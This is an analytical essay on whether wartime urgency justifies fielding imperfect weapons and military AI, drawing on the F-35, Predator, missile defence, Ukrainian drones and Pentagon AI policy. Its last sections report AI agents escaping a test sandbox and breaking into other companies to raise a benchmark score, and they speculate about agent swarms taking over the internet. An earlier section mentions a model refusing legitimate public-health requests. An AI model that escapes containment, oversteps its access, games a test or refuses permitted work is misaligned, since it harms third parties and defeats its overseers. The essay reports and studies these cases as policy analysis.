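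Early delivery might also prevent a war. If having the escorts early cut the chance of a $10 billion war by half a percentage point, it would be worth $50 million, enough to cover the whole cost of accepting them. But nobody can measure such a small effect, so an official who wants to hurry can always assume it. The chance of war also changes over time, and Britain was right to hurry Chain Home in the late 1930s, when war was becoming more likely.

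In peacetime, commanders can more easily spare equipment for repair, but they learn less from using it because exercises may not resemble combat. The US Navy's exercises with the Mark 14 torpedo never showed that it ran too deep.

### Buying the F-35 before testing it

The F-35 is a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the US armed forces and their allies. The Department of Defense started the programme in October 2001 and planned from the start to develop, test and manufacture the aircraft at the same time. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed it every year since.

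Combat aircraft normally go through developmental tests, which show whether the design works, and then operational tests, which show whether it works in realistic combat conditions. In June 2012, GAO reported that the Defense Department planned to buy 365 F-35s for $69 billion before developmental flight tests were over. By the following March, the plan was to buy 289 for $57.8 billion before that point, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2013). Pilots had completed about a third of the test flights, and testers had confirmed that the aircraft met just over 11% of its contract specifications.

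The F-35 programme bought many aircraft before testing was finished. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2018) found that all 213 aircraft bought and delivered so far needed retrofits, and that the programme expected to have bought more than 501 by the end of operational testing. When the last of those tests took place in September 2023, the manufacturer had delivered over 900 aircraft, more than a third of the planned total. The Defense Department approved full-rate production in March 2024, but GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2024) notes that the factories had already been working at or near that rate for several years.

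### Was the overlap worth it?

Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the F-35's concurrency "acquisition malpractice" in 2012, according to *More on the F-35 Concurrency Horrors*, by the campaign group POGO. The retrofit bill alone does not justify so harsh a verdict. In 2018 the programme put it at $1.4 billion, about a third of one per cent of the cost of acquiring the aircraft. That was down from the September 2012 estimate, which Drew, a journalist at FlightGlobal, reported as $2.57 billion.

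Officials told GAO that it was reasonable to fix some of the F-35's faults while production continued. Many of the faults appeared only in durability tests, which simulate years of flying, and waiting for every such test would take a long time. Waiting also costs money. By 2013 the armed services were spending about $8 billion on extending the lives of older aircraft and buying new ones because the F-35 was late. It entered service five to six years behind the original schedule. If testing first had lengthened this delay by a fifth, or just over a year, that spending would have risen at the same rate by about $1.6 billion, nearly as much as the $1.7 billion that GAO then expected the programme to spend on rework.

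This defence is reasonable, but the retrofit bill leaves out much of the harm. Lockheed Martin has delivered every batch of F-35s with known departures from the contract. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) counted 830 different departures, and 475 were still unresolved in March 2025, some of them after 15 years. Parts had cracked, corroded or worn out too early. Programme officials attributed most of these problems to the deliberate overlap of development and production. They said most were low risk, but they had no data to support this because the details were scattered across hundreds of documents.

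Some faults became too expensive to fix. In 2008 Lockheed Martin discovered that the aircraft's cooling system needed more air from the engine than its designers had expected. When the company asked for a change to the engine in 2013, officials decided it was too late and accepted that engines would wear out sooner. The extra wear added $38 billion to the programme's estimated lifetime cost, about 27 times the retrofit bill. Concurrency was only partly responsible, since engineers had already finished designing and verifying the engine, and a change at that stage would have been expensive in any programme. But continuing to order aircraft makes such changes harder, because each new one must also be altered.

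The same thing has happened with upgrades. Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft for a new set of computers that was not ready, and by May 2025 the department had accepted 174 F-35s that could not fight. Officials thought accepting aircraft was less risky than leaving more than 100 parked at the company's sites. They withheld about $5 million per aircraft and used the aircraft for training, so the early deliveries had some value. In 2024, the head of the F-35 Joint Program Office told Congress that concurrency was the most critical challenge for the upgrade. In June 2026, Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reported that six aircraft had arrived with no radar because the new one was late.

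GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 44% of the time in 2025, down from 67% in 2021, and all of their missions 25% of the time. The programme's target is 80% for at least one mission. At that rate, a fleet of 440 would have as many aircraft able to fly a mission, on average, as the present fleet of 800. The programme office wants an extra $13.7 billion by 2031 to reach the target.

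Most of this shortfall probably comes from missing spare parts, slow repairs and corrosion rather than from untested designs. Concurrency still contributes, because mechanics must maintain several versions of the aircraft, each with different parts and procedures. Officials also admitted that they had prioritized buying aircraft over building repair depots, which is another form of haste. Outsiders now have less information about whether production is improving. Allison (2026), in *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report*, writes that the Pentagon has blocked that year's report on production and upgrades, for the first time in two decades.

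The F-35 programme's main mistake was the scale of the overlap between testing and production. Testers needed some aircraft and pilots needed others to train on, but neither group needed 900. Smaller orders might have raised the price of each aircraft and disrupted suppliers, but they would also have left fewer aircraft to repair. In most years, the chance of needing several hundred F-35s at short notice was low.

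### A drone that failed its tests

The Predator, an unmanned aircraft that could watch an area for many hours, seems to support the opposite conclusion. The US military used early models for surveillance in the Balkans. According to *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2022), the Air Force then began work on arming it in spring 1999, and it was in use over Afghanistan by October 2001.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Little Predator That Could* recounts that shortly before that war, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judged the Predator "not operationally effective or suitable". AccessWDUN (2002) reported that the Predator could not take off in rain, snow, ice, fog or frost, and that its cameras were not accurate enough to pinpoint targets. One in eight of the Air Force's Predators had crashed in the previous six months. Yet in November 2001 a CIA-operated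 Predator fired missiles that helped destroy an al-Qaida leadership compound near Kabul, and President Bush soon asked for $158 million to buy 22 more Predators and upgrade the existing ones.

The testers were right that the Predator fell short of the Pentagon's requirements, but commanders in Afghanistan had to choose between a fragile drone, no drone and a crewed aircraft. Dowding had defended radar in similar terms in 1940. Inside Defense reported that the Air Force's own testers considered the Predator troubled but still effective and suitable enough. In an October 2001 briefing published by the Federation of American Scientists, a Pentagon official called such drones "attritable", meaning that the military could accept losing some, especially if the alternative was losing an aircrew.

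The test director drew a different conclusion from that autumn, arguing in DOT&E's 2001 annual report that the September 11 attacks had confirmed the importance of fielding weapons that worked, because there might be no time to fix them once a war began. This is a good argument for testing in peacetime, when there is more time, but it was a weaker argument for grounding the Predators that already existed.

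### Interceptors that nobody could test by using

In December 2002 President Bush ordered the Pentagon to field a defence against long-range missiles by 2004. Its interceptors are rockets kept in silos. Each carries a kill vehicle, which has to find an incoming warhead in space and collide with it. In 2003 GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency had matured only two of the system's ten critical technologies.

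The agency fielded some interceptors quickly, but it had only ten by the end of 2005 instead of the planned 20. It also exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal for missile defence by about $1 billion, mainly because of the cost of maintaining fielded equipment. According to GAO, flight tests were running so late that the agency could not verify how well the system worked. GAO's auditors also doubted some of the interceptors because the programme had neglected quality control.

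The agency later had to retrofit the first interceptors. SpaceNews reported that a similar problem stopped production of an improved version and raised the cost of confirming that it worked from $236 million to $1 billion.

In July 2004, before the first interceptor was in place, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* warned that the system would have no demonstrated ability to defend anyone, and called for realistic tests first. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon replied to such criticism that it could test missile defences realistically only after building and deploying them. That is a reason to build a few interceptors for testing, but not to present them to the public as a working defence.

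A better argument for the early deployment is that a city is no worse off with an interceptor that misses than with none. Suppose there was a one in 1,000 chance of a nuclear attack during the years it gained, and a 20% chance that the interceptors would stop it. If the attack would cost $5 trillion, the interceptors would have been worth $1 billion. But if the chance of an attack was one in 10,000, they would have been worth only $100 million, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. The argument also assumes that trusting the system did not lead leaders to take greater risks.

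The case for early fielding was stronger for the Predator because crews flew it regularly, which soon exposed its weaknesses and let engineers change the next aircraft. A crash cost a few million dollars and killed no crew. DOT&E's *MQ-9 Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS)* later found the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, suitable for service and effective as a strike aircraft.

Putting interceptors into silos early did almost nothing to answer the most important question, which was whether they could hit a warhead. Crews can learn how to maintain an interceptor in its silo, but only a launch can show whether it would hit, so nearly all the useful evidence has to come from tests. Tests are expensive and therefore rare, and a few results prove little. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system at one point failed three tests in a row, but a system that works half the time would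 do that one time in eight.

### Ukraine's disposable drones

For Ukraine, which has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since 2022, the need is certain and immediate. It relies heavily on small attack drones, many of which a pilot steers into the target using video from an onboard camera. Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre, or at least 2.4 million over the year. The defence minister counted 819,737 successful strikes, all confirmed by video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans*.

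These figures imply about one hit for every three drones. The estimate is rough, because some drones can fly repeatedly and others only carry out surveillance. Fibre-optic drones, which pilots control through a long cable, do worse, missing as much as 80% of the time according to Army Technology. Not every miss comes from a defect, since some drones never find a suitable target. At that rate, a unit needs five drones for each hit, which is acceptable if five drones are cheaper than another way of destroying the target and no crew is at risk.

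Both sides also revise their equipment very quickly. Army Technology says a new countermeasure can make even the best drones redundant within weeks, while Ukraine's military describes changes every few months (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*). Fibre-optic drones, which have no radio signal to jam, rose from about a fifth to 70% of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). Defences change just as fast. In early summer 2026, nearly half of Russia's jet-powered attack drones were getting past Ukrainian defences, but a few months later Ukraine was intercepting 77.4% of them (Muchitsch, 2026, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*).

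When equipment becomes obsolete this quickly, delay can waste much of its useful life. If Russia will find a way to defeat a type of drone in three months whatever Ukraine does, one more month of testing uses up a third of the time the drone is useful. Delay may not shorten that time if the enemy can start adapting only after seeing the weapon. Ukraine's FP-1 long-range drone apparently surprised Russian air defences in late 2024. Its success rate then fell steeply over a long period, though Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* reported signs of recovery in June 2026. Another month of testing would have postponed the FP-1's successful period without necessarily shortening it.

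Urgency does not excuse every fault, even in Ukraine. In November 2026 Lika Volovych, a veteran who works for the drone company Noctis, complained in RBC-Ukraine's *Військові мають воювати, а не доробляти дрони за виробників* that crews should not have to re-solder and adjust drones themselves. If hundreds of crews are making the same repair, the manufacturer could probably do it faster, so leaving it to soldiers saves no time and takes them away from the fighting.

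### The American reforms of November 2025

On 7 November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced that the Defense Acquisition System would become the Warfighting Acquisition System. His memorandum placed military purchasing on a "wartime footing", according to Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025). "Speed to delivery is now our organizing principle," he said in a speech reported by MeriTalk. A leaked version of the memorandum described fewer reviews, rewards for contractors who deliver on time, and more authority for the people closest to each programme, according to The Washington Times (2025).

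Supporters point to real delays. *Unleashing the Warfighting Acquisition System* argues that promising prototypes rarely reach the forces, while commanders depend on 30-year-old systems that are often ready less than half the time. Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process* adds that the old process favoured sophisticated weapons over basic supplies such as ammunition while China was rapidly expanding its arsenal. These are strong arguments for making more of what already works, as the Liberty yards did with an old steam engine, but weaker ones for buying something that may not work. The F-35 itself is now ready less than half the time.

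Hegseth also argued that the department would have failed if soldiers died because it took too long to equip them. That is true, but soldiers can also die because their equipment fails. In peacetime he would need to show that the months saved are likely to matter, but he assumes this by using the phrase "wartime footing."

Reviews are also unlikely to be the main cause of delay. All 110 F-35s that Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, and GAO blamed unfinished hardware and software and a shortage of parts. Fewer reviews would not have fixed the shortage, and Steptoe accepts that the reforms will not solve every supply chain problem. Rewards for on-time delivery can also fail. The F-35 contracts let Lockheed Martin earn part of its on-time bonus for aircraft that were up to 60 days late. When it became clear that the company would miss most of a later bonus,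 officials let it earn some of the money for other work.

Developers can work faster without testing less. GAO found that leading companies develop products quickly by designing, testing and building them in repeated cycles, and it recommended wider use of digital models that engineers can test in simulation. The reforms could encourage this, but two weeks after the announcement, *The Department of War's New Acquisition Strategy* (2025), from the law firm Venable, still found it very hard to tell what they would mean in practice. Much depends on whether officials apply the rule differently to different weapons. Crews who fly a drone every day will soon find its faults even if it skips a review, but a fault in an interceptor waiting in a silo could go unnoticed until the interceptor is needed.

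## Does the wartime record justify fielding imperfect AI in armed forces?

Two months after announcing his purchasing reforms, Pete Hegseth applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence. In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and to approach such tradeoffs "as if we were at war". The strategy listed testing and certification among the areas where leaders should remove "blockers", and set up a board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not written into law. It also called for AI companies' latest models to be in service within 30 days of public release.

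The American Bureau of Shipping's 1942 instruction was narrower than Hegseth's strategy, because it covered only ships and still required them to be serviceable. Hegseth's strategy covers everything from office chatbots to software that helps with "kill chain execution" (the steps from finding a target to striking it), and it sets no minimum level of reliability for any of them.

### What does "imperfect alignment" mean?

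In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers train a language model on huge amounts of text and then adjust it with further training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Even after this training, the model may do things they did not want.

Misalignment differs from ordinary inaccuracy. A model that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher because the photograph is blurred is inaccurate, but it is also misaligned if it reports the launcher as certain because its training rewarded confident answers. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from a lawsuit between the AI company Anthropic and the department, treats it as undisputed that the risk is greater when a model acts with little or no human supervision.

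The strategy does not define "alignment," and Hegseth may only have been accepting that offices would sometimes get ahead of policy or buy systems that did not fit together. That risk would be fairly easy to accept. Elsewhere he tells officials to make sure that existing guidance "aligns" with his instructions, and the sentence about imperfect alignment comes in a passage on cycle times and adoption rates. But most readers of a document about AI will probably assume the technical meaning, and an officer who did so could cite the sentence as permission to field a model that sometimes ignores its instructions.

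### The case for moving quickly

The department has good reasons to hurry. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) that America's adversaries are investing heavily in the technology. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the department used too little AI in the past. Soldiers also need time to learn what a new tool is good for, so a force that waits for a perfect model may face an enemy that has practised for years with an imperfect one.

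Much of the work is also clerical. Two of the strategy's seven leading projects are administrative, and one of these, GenAI.mil, offers commercial models to the department's three million personnel. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI. A staff officer can correct or ignore a clumsy summary of a supply report, so holding back the software for a year to improve its summaries would probably waste more time than it saved.

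The strategy also treats use as a way of learning. It calls for feedback from operators within days and describes failure as a way to speed up improvement. Vauxhall's engineers improved the Churchill tank similarly, by working with the regiments that drove it. Software should be easier to change than a tank.

But the district court's order describes several obstacles to this kind of learning. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot update it like conventional software. To correct it, the company has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. A unit that has spent three months learning where one model makes mistakes may then receive a replacement that makes different ones.

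The engineers who could correct a fault also see little of it. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts or, on the government version of Claude, see the monitoring software's scores, so it depends on the department to report problems. Secrecy is a good reason for this arrangement, but it leaves AI engineers with much less contact with users than Vauxhall's had. Unless the department collects the evidence itself, the company will learn very little from early use.

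Urgency is a stronger argument for fielding imperfect AI than it was in January. In April 2026 a federal appeals court described the United States as being in an active military conflict, so officials no longer had to base the argument on a hypothetical war. But Britain in 1940 had reason to think that the next few months might decide whether it survived. The American conflict is more limited, so it makes some uses of AI urgent, but not all.

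### The case against

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that armed forces risk holding AI to a lower standard than their other equipment. Engineers who build safety-critical systems, such as nuclear plants, must show that the risk of failure stays below an agreed limit. Khlaaf and West think AI developers have replaced this approach with vaguer ideas of safety and used talk of an arms race to justify the change.

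This objection is strong for weapons. A department that wants to know how often a fuse fails has no obvious reason to ask for less evidence about the software that chooses the target. The objection is weaker for office software, which armed forces have never tested to the standard of a nuclear plant. An absolute limit on errors can also mislead, because tired analysts make mistakes too, and the comparison that matters is between the AI and the people or equipment it replaces.

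A failure could also spread much further than a cracked deck, which disabled one Liberty ship, because a fault in a language model is present in every copy. If the department meets its 30-day target at all levels of command, thousands of units could acquire the same fault within weeks, and an enemy who found it could exploit it everywhere. Buying from several companies reduces this danger only if their models fail in different ways. The companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may share weaknesses, as the B-29 and B-32 bombers shared an engine.

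Finally, users may not notice a failure. A submarine captain who fired a Mark 14 torpedo at night often couldn't tell a dud from a miss. Someone who receives a computer-generated target list has a similar problem, because a wrong entry looks just like a right one. The error may remain hidden after the strike if nobody can safely visit the site.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how the armed forces could use Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but refused to drop two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It objected to surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds and to autonomous weapons largely over reliability.

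In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He thought fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, might one day prove critical too. But he wrote that current AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for them, and that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve the systems.

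A supplier's opinion of its own product deserves some weight, especially when it is unfavourable. Anthropic's refusal put at risk an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. The company also had a reputation for caution to protect, so its motives were not purely technical. Its judgement applies to the models of early 2026, and it announced a new one, Mythos, that April. A more capable model may be more reliable at choosing targets, but this would have to be tested.

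Vauxhall warned the army about the Churchill's defects but left it to decide what to do with the tank, whereas Anthropic tried to rule out a use of its AI by contract. Hegseth told the company in February that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a supplier with this kind of control creates uncertainty in operations. That is a reasonable concern, since a commander under attack should not have to call a company for permission.

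If two accounts are correct, however, the restriction caused the department almost no delay in early 2026. Amodei wrote that, to the company's knowledge, neither exception had slowed the adoption of its models. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The department could reply that plans change, and that it is better to settle such questions before a battle than during one. That is a reason to write clear terms or find a second supplier for autonomous weapons, but it is not evidence that the current model was good enough to use in them.

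Instead, the government punished the company. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The department then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Officials had 180 days to remove a tool that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities".

Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. On 27 August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November.

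At the May hearing in Washington, one judge called Claude "still unpredictable" and another called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model and relied on its distrust of Anthropic. Unpredictability therefore counts equally against the models that replace Claude and is a reason to test all of them more carefully.

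### Office assistance and target selection

The five questions for judging whether to accept a defect have very different answers for office assistance and target selection.

| | Office assistance | Target selection |
|---|---|---|
| Does accepting faults save time? | Yes, if staff can start using a better tool weeks earlier | Not much, because basic tests are quick |
| Is the loss bounded? | Usually, as most mistakes waste time or money | No, as mistakes kill people and many units may share them |
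| Can people repair it in use? | Often, as readers notice many of the mistakes | Only if someone investigates strikes and reports the errors |
| Is there a fallback? | Staff can do the work themselves | Analysts can choose targets if they stay in practice |
| Is the need urgent? | Seldom | Sometimes, during a battle |

Suppose a new office model saves each user 15 minutes a week more than the old one, but has a fault that wastes five minutes a week. If the department tested it for a month before release, each user would lose about 65 minutes of savings. The fault would take 13 weeks to waste that much, so the department should release the model at once if it expects to correct the fault within three months. This is a good argument for the 30-day target, as long as somebody is looking for faults.

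Some office work is riskier. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (October 2026) reported that the department would try using AI to manage its classification of secrets. A person can correct the label if the software wrongly marks a document as secret, but nobody can undo the mistake if it marks a secret as harmless and someone publishes it. The department should therefore base how much it tests a system on what the system's errors could do, even for office work.

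The case for fielding AI quickly is stronger for target selection, but skipping the tests would save little time. A model with an error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 test images without a mistake. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.1%, testers would need the model to get through about 3,000 images without a mistake. A computer can process that many images quickly. Collecting and labelling them takes much longer, but testers can do most of that work in advance and reuse the images for each new model.

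Such a test would not prove a model reliable, because enemies change their camouflage and images from a desert reveal little about how a model will perform in snow. But a quick test that catches only the worst models is worth running, as it would have been for the Mark 14. Testing also doesn't have to slow development, as the leading companies in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) show.

AI can also cause more mistakes even with a lower error rate, because it increases the number of decisions. If analysts choose 100 targets a week and get 3% of them wrong, they make three mistakes. A model with a 2% error rate would make ten if it let the force attack 500 targets a week. The force would also hit many more of the right targets, which might shorten the war and save lives. But if the extra targets matter less than the first hundred, the additional mistakes may not be worth it. Human review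 would also be a weaker safeguard, since the same staff would have a fifth as much time to check each target.

Hugh Dowding used unreliable early radar as evidence about where aircraft were, which suggests a middle course for imperfect AI. Maven, a Pentagon system that began in 2017, can be used in a similar way. It identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to anything unusual. They can then compare what it finds with other evidence before anyone attacks. An imperfect system is much easier to justify in that role than in a weapon that picks its own targets, but the advantage disappears if analysts get used to approving whatever the software finds.

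### A reliability standard without a number

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that sounds more careful than Hegseth's strategy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines these terms as follows:

- Reliability is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions".
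- Robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended conditions.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary.

Steerability is close to what researchers mean by alignment, so the president required agencies to assure something Hegseth had been willing to give up for speed. Including robustness was also wise, since the Liberty ships' steel was, in the memorandum's terms, reliable under test conditions but not robust.

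*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of the memorandum by Nguyen and Horowitz. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, calls its "without failure" standard precise but only as good as the means of verifying it. "Precise" is too generous, because the standard, read literally, would exclude every existing model. If it means an acceptable rate of failure, someone has to specify that rate, and the right rate for drafting letters would be reckless for choosing targets.

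The memorandum also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and to provide the most advanced models "without delay". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, sees more continuity than change from the Biden administration's policy. Both readings are plausible because the memorandum calls for speed and assurance without explaining what officials should do when the two conflict. Under Hegseth's strategy, officials should choose speed in that case.

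Much therefore depends on the detailed rules. The memorandum gave the department 90 days, until early September, to revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December. Standard methods for testing national security AI were due for internal review in early October. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Congress has also begun to act. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

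### How well have deployed systems worked?

Public evidence about performance is thin. Anthropic told the California court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance. That is encouraging, but it comes from the supplier, and users can be satisfied with a system that makes errors. The best-documented fault is mild. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. Early use is good at finding faults like this because users can see the refusals, and Anthropic worked with the agency to resolve the problem.

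A GAO review provides more evidence about whether the department would notice a less obvious fault. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their project matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and that three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) adds that the projects included automatic target recognition. Ten selected projects cannot represent all 378 uses, but the answers about monitoring are worrying for a policy that relies on learning from use.

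The office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible AI principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Filling the other seven would cost the Pentagon very little and need not delay any project. GAO notes that the Pentagon adopted the principles partly to get AI into use faster, because people are quicker to use equipment they trust.

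The department is planning a larger role for autonomous weapons. In the autumn Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that its planners now had deadlines. The command could be useful if it makes someone clearly responsible for testing these weapons and recording their mistakes. But it will repeat the main error of the F-35 programme, with weapons that can choose whom to attack, if it starts buying them in large numbers before the department has decided how reliable they must be.

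## Does the wartime record justify racing to build more capable AI?

An army that fields a faulty AI model can usually withdraw it and go back to an older one. AI companies face a larger decision, because they are building more capable models before anyone knows how to control them reliably. The usual defence is that a rival will build them first if they wait. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that when several AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump warned that tighter safety rules could give China an edge. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that a commission advising Congress on China had already recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

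These are versions of the race argument, that people should accept a technology's risks because a rival will otherwise gain a harmful lead. It has four premises:

1. A rival will build the technology anyway.
2. Arriving second would be very costly.
3. The flaws are bounded, and people can repair them in use.
4. Our haste does not make the rival hastier.

The Liberty ships met all four conditions fairly well. Germany was already sinking merchant ships, and American restraint would not have stopped it. Late delivery would have been very harmful in 1942. Cracks destroyed only a handful of ships, and yards could reinforce the others. Germany was already at war and had little room to speed up in response.

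A crack in a Liberty ship harmed only the side that built it, so Germany had no reason to want American hulls to be sound. An AI system that escaped control might also harm its builder's enemies, which makes the failure worse but gives rivals a common interest in preventing it.

### Would a rival build it anyway?

No country can end AI development by stopping on its own. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard disputes much of what Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written about China, but agrees with him that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

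The race argument depends on a stronger and more doubtful claim, that the rival would build more capable AI about as soon whether or not the leader hurried. Some developers improve their models by distillation, or training them on a stronger model's outputs, and Willison (2026) quotes Amodei calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". To the extent that followers learn from the leader in this way, a leader who slows down also slows them. Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

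Many of the rivals are American companies, and several say they would slow down if the others did. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for this on 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by that night. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had opposed a slowdown two days earlier, and ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it too. Neither the American nor the Chinese government joined in. Agreeing in public is easy for an executive, so this is weak evidence of what the companies would do. Still, the first premise treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, and here it seems to depend partly on what everyone else does.

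### What would second place cost?

People who think a lead in AI is vital worry mainly about dictatorship. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei called China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". A government that could automate surveillance and police work would need far fewer willing people to stay in power, and one far ahead in AI might be able to dictate terms to other countries.

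Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would cover, how large it would be and how long it would last. He also asks why a slightly better model should matter more than factories, energy, alliances or logistics. Katzke and Futerman argue that for a decisive military advantage, AI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, because rivals can keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate is not defenseless.

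These points count heavily against the idea that a lead of a few months in today's models is decisive, but less heavily if AI speeds up its own development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says this began in earnest around the summer of 2026. Suppose two developers each double some useful capability every six months, and one is six months ahead. The leader's model is always twice as capable as the other's. If both start doubling every two months, the same six-month lead makes the leader's model eight times as capable. Capability does not come in such neat units, but the example shows how a lead that hardly matters now could later matter a great deal.

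### Can people repair the faults in time?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach forced the company to pause training.

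The incident fits the third premise in one sense, because people found a fault they could study while the damage was small and nobody was hurt. Similarly, the *Schenectady* broke in half at a dock and not in mid-ocean. Amodei doubts that the next such fault will do so little damage. He thinks that in six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's guess about systems that do not exist yet, but he is right to focus on how much harm a system can do before anyone notices and stops it. A more capable system can do more harm in that time, and if it is good at deception it may also take longer to catch.

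The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rearrange their work around it and are slow to trust it where mistakes are dangerous. Most faults would then appear on a small scale, and people would have time to correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient than try to stop the technology.

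This view is persuasive about hospitals, factories and government offices, where a capable model is useless until someone changes how the place works. It is less reassuring about the July incident, which happened during a developer's own tests, because slow adoption does not protect anyone from a system that escapes before any customer has adopted it.

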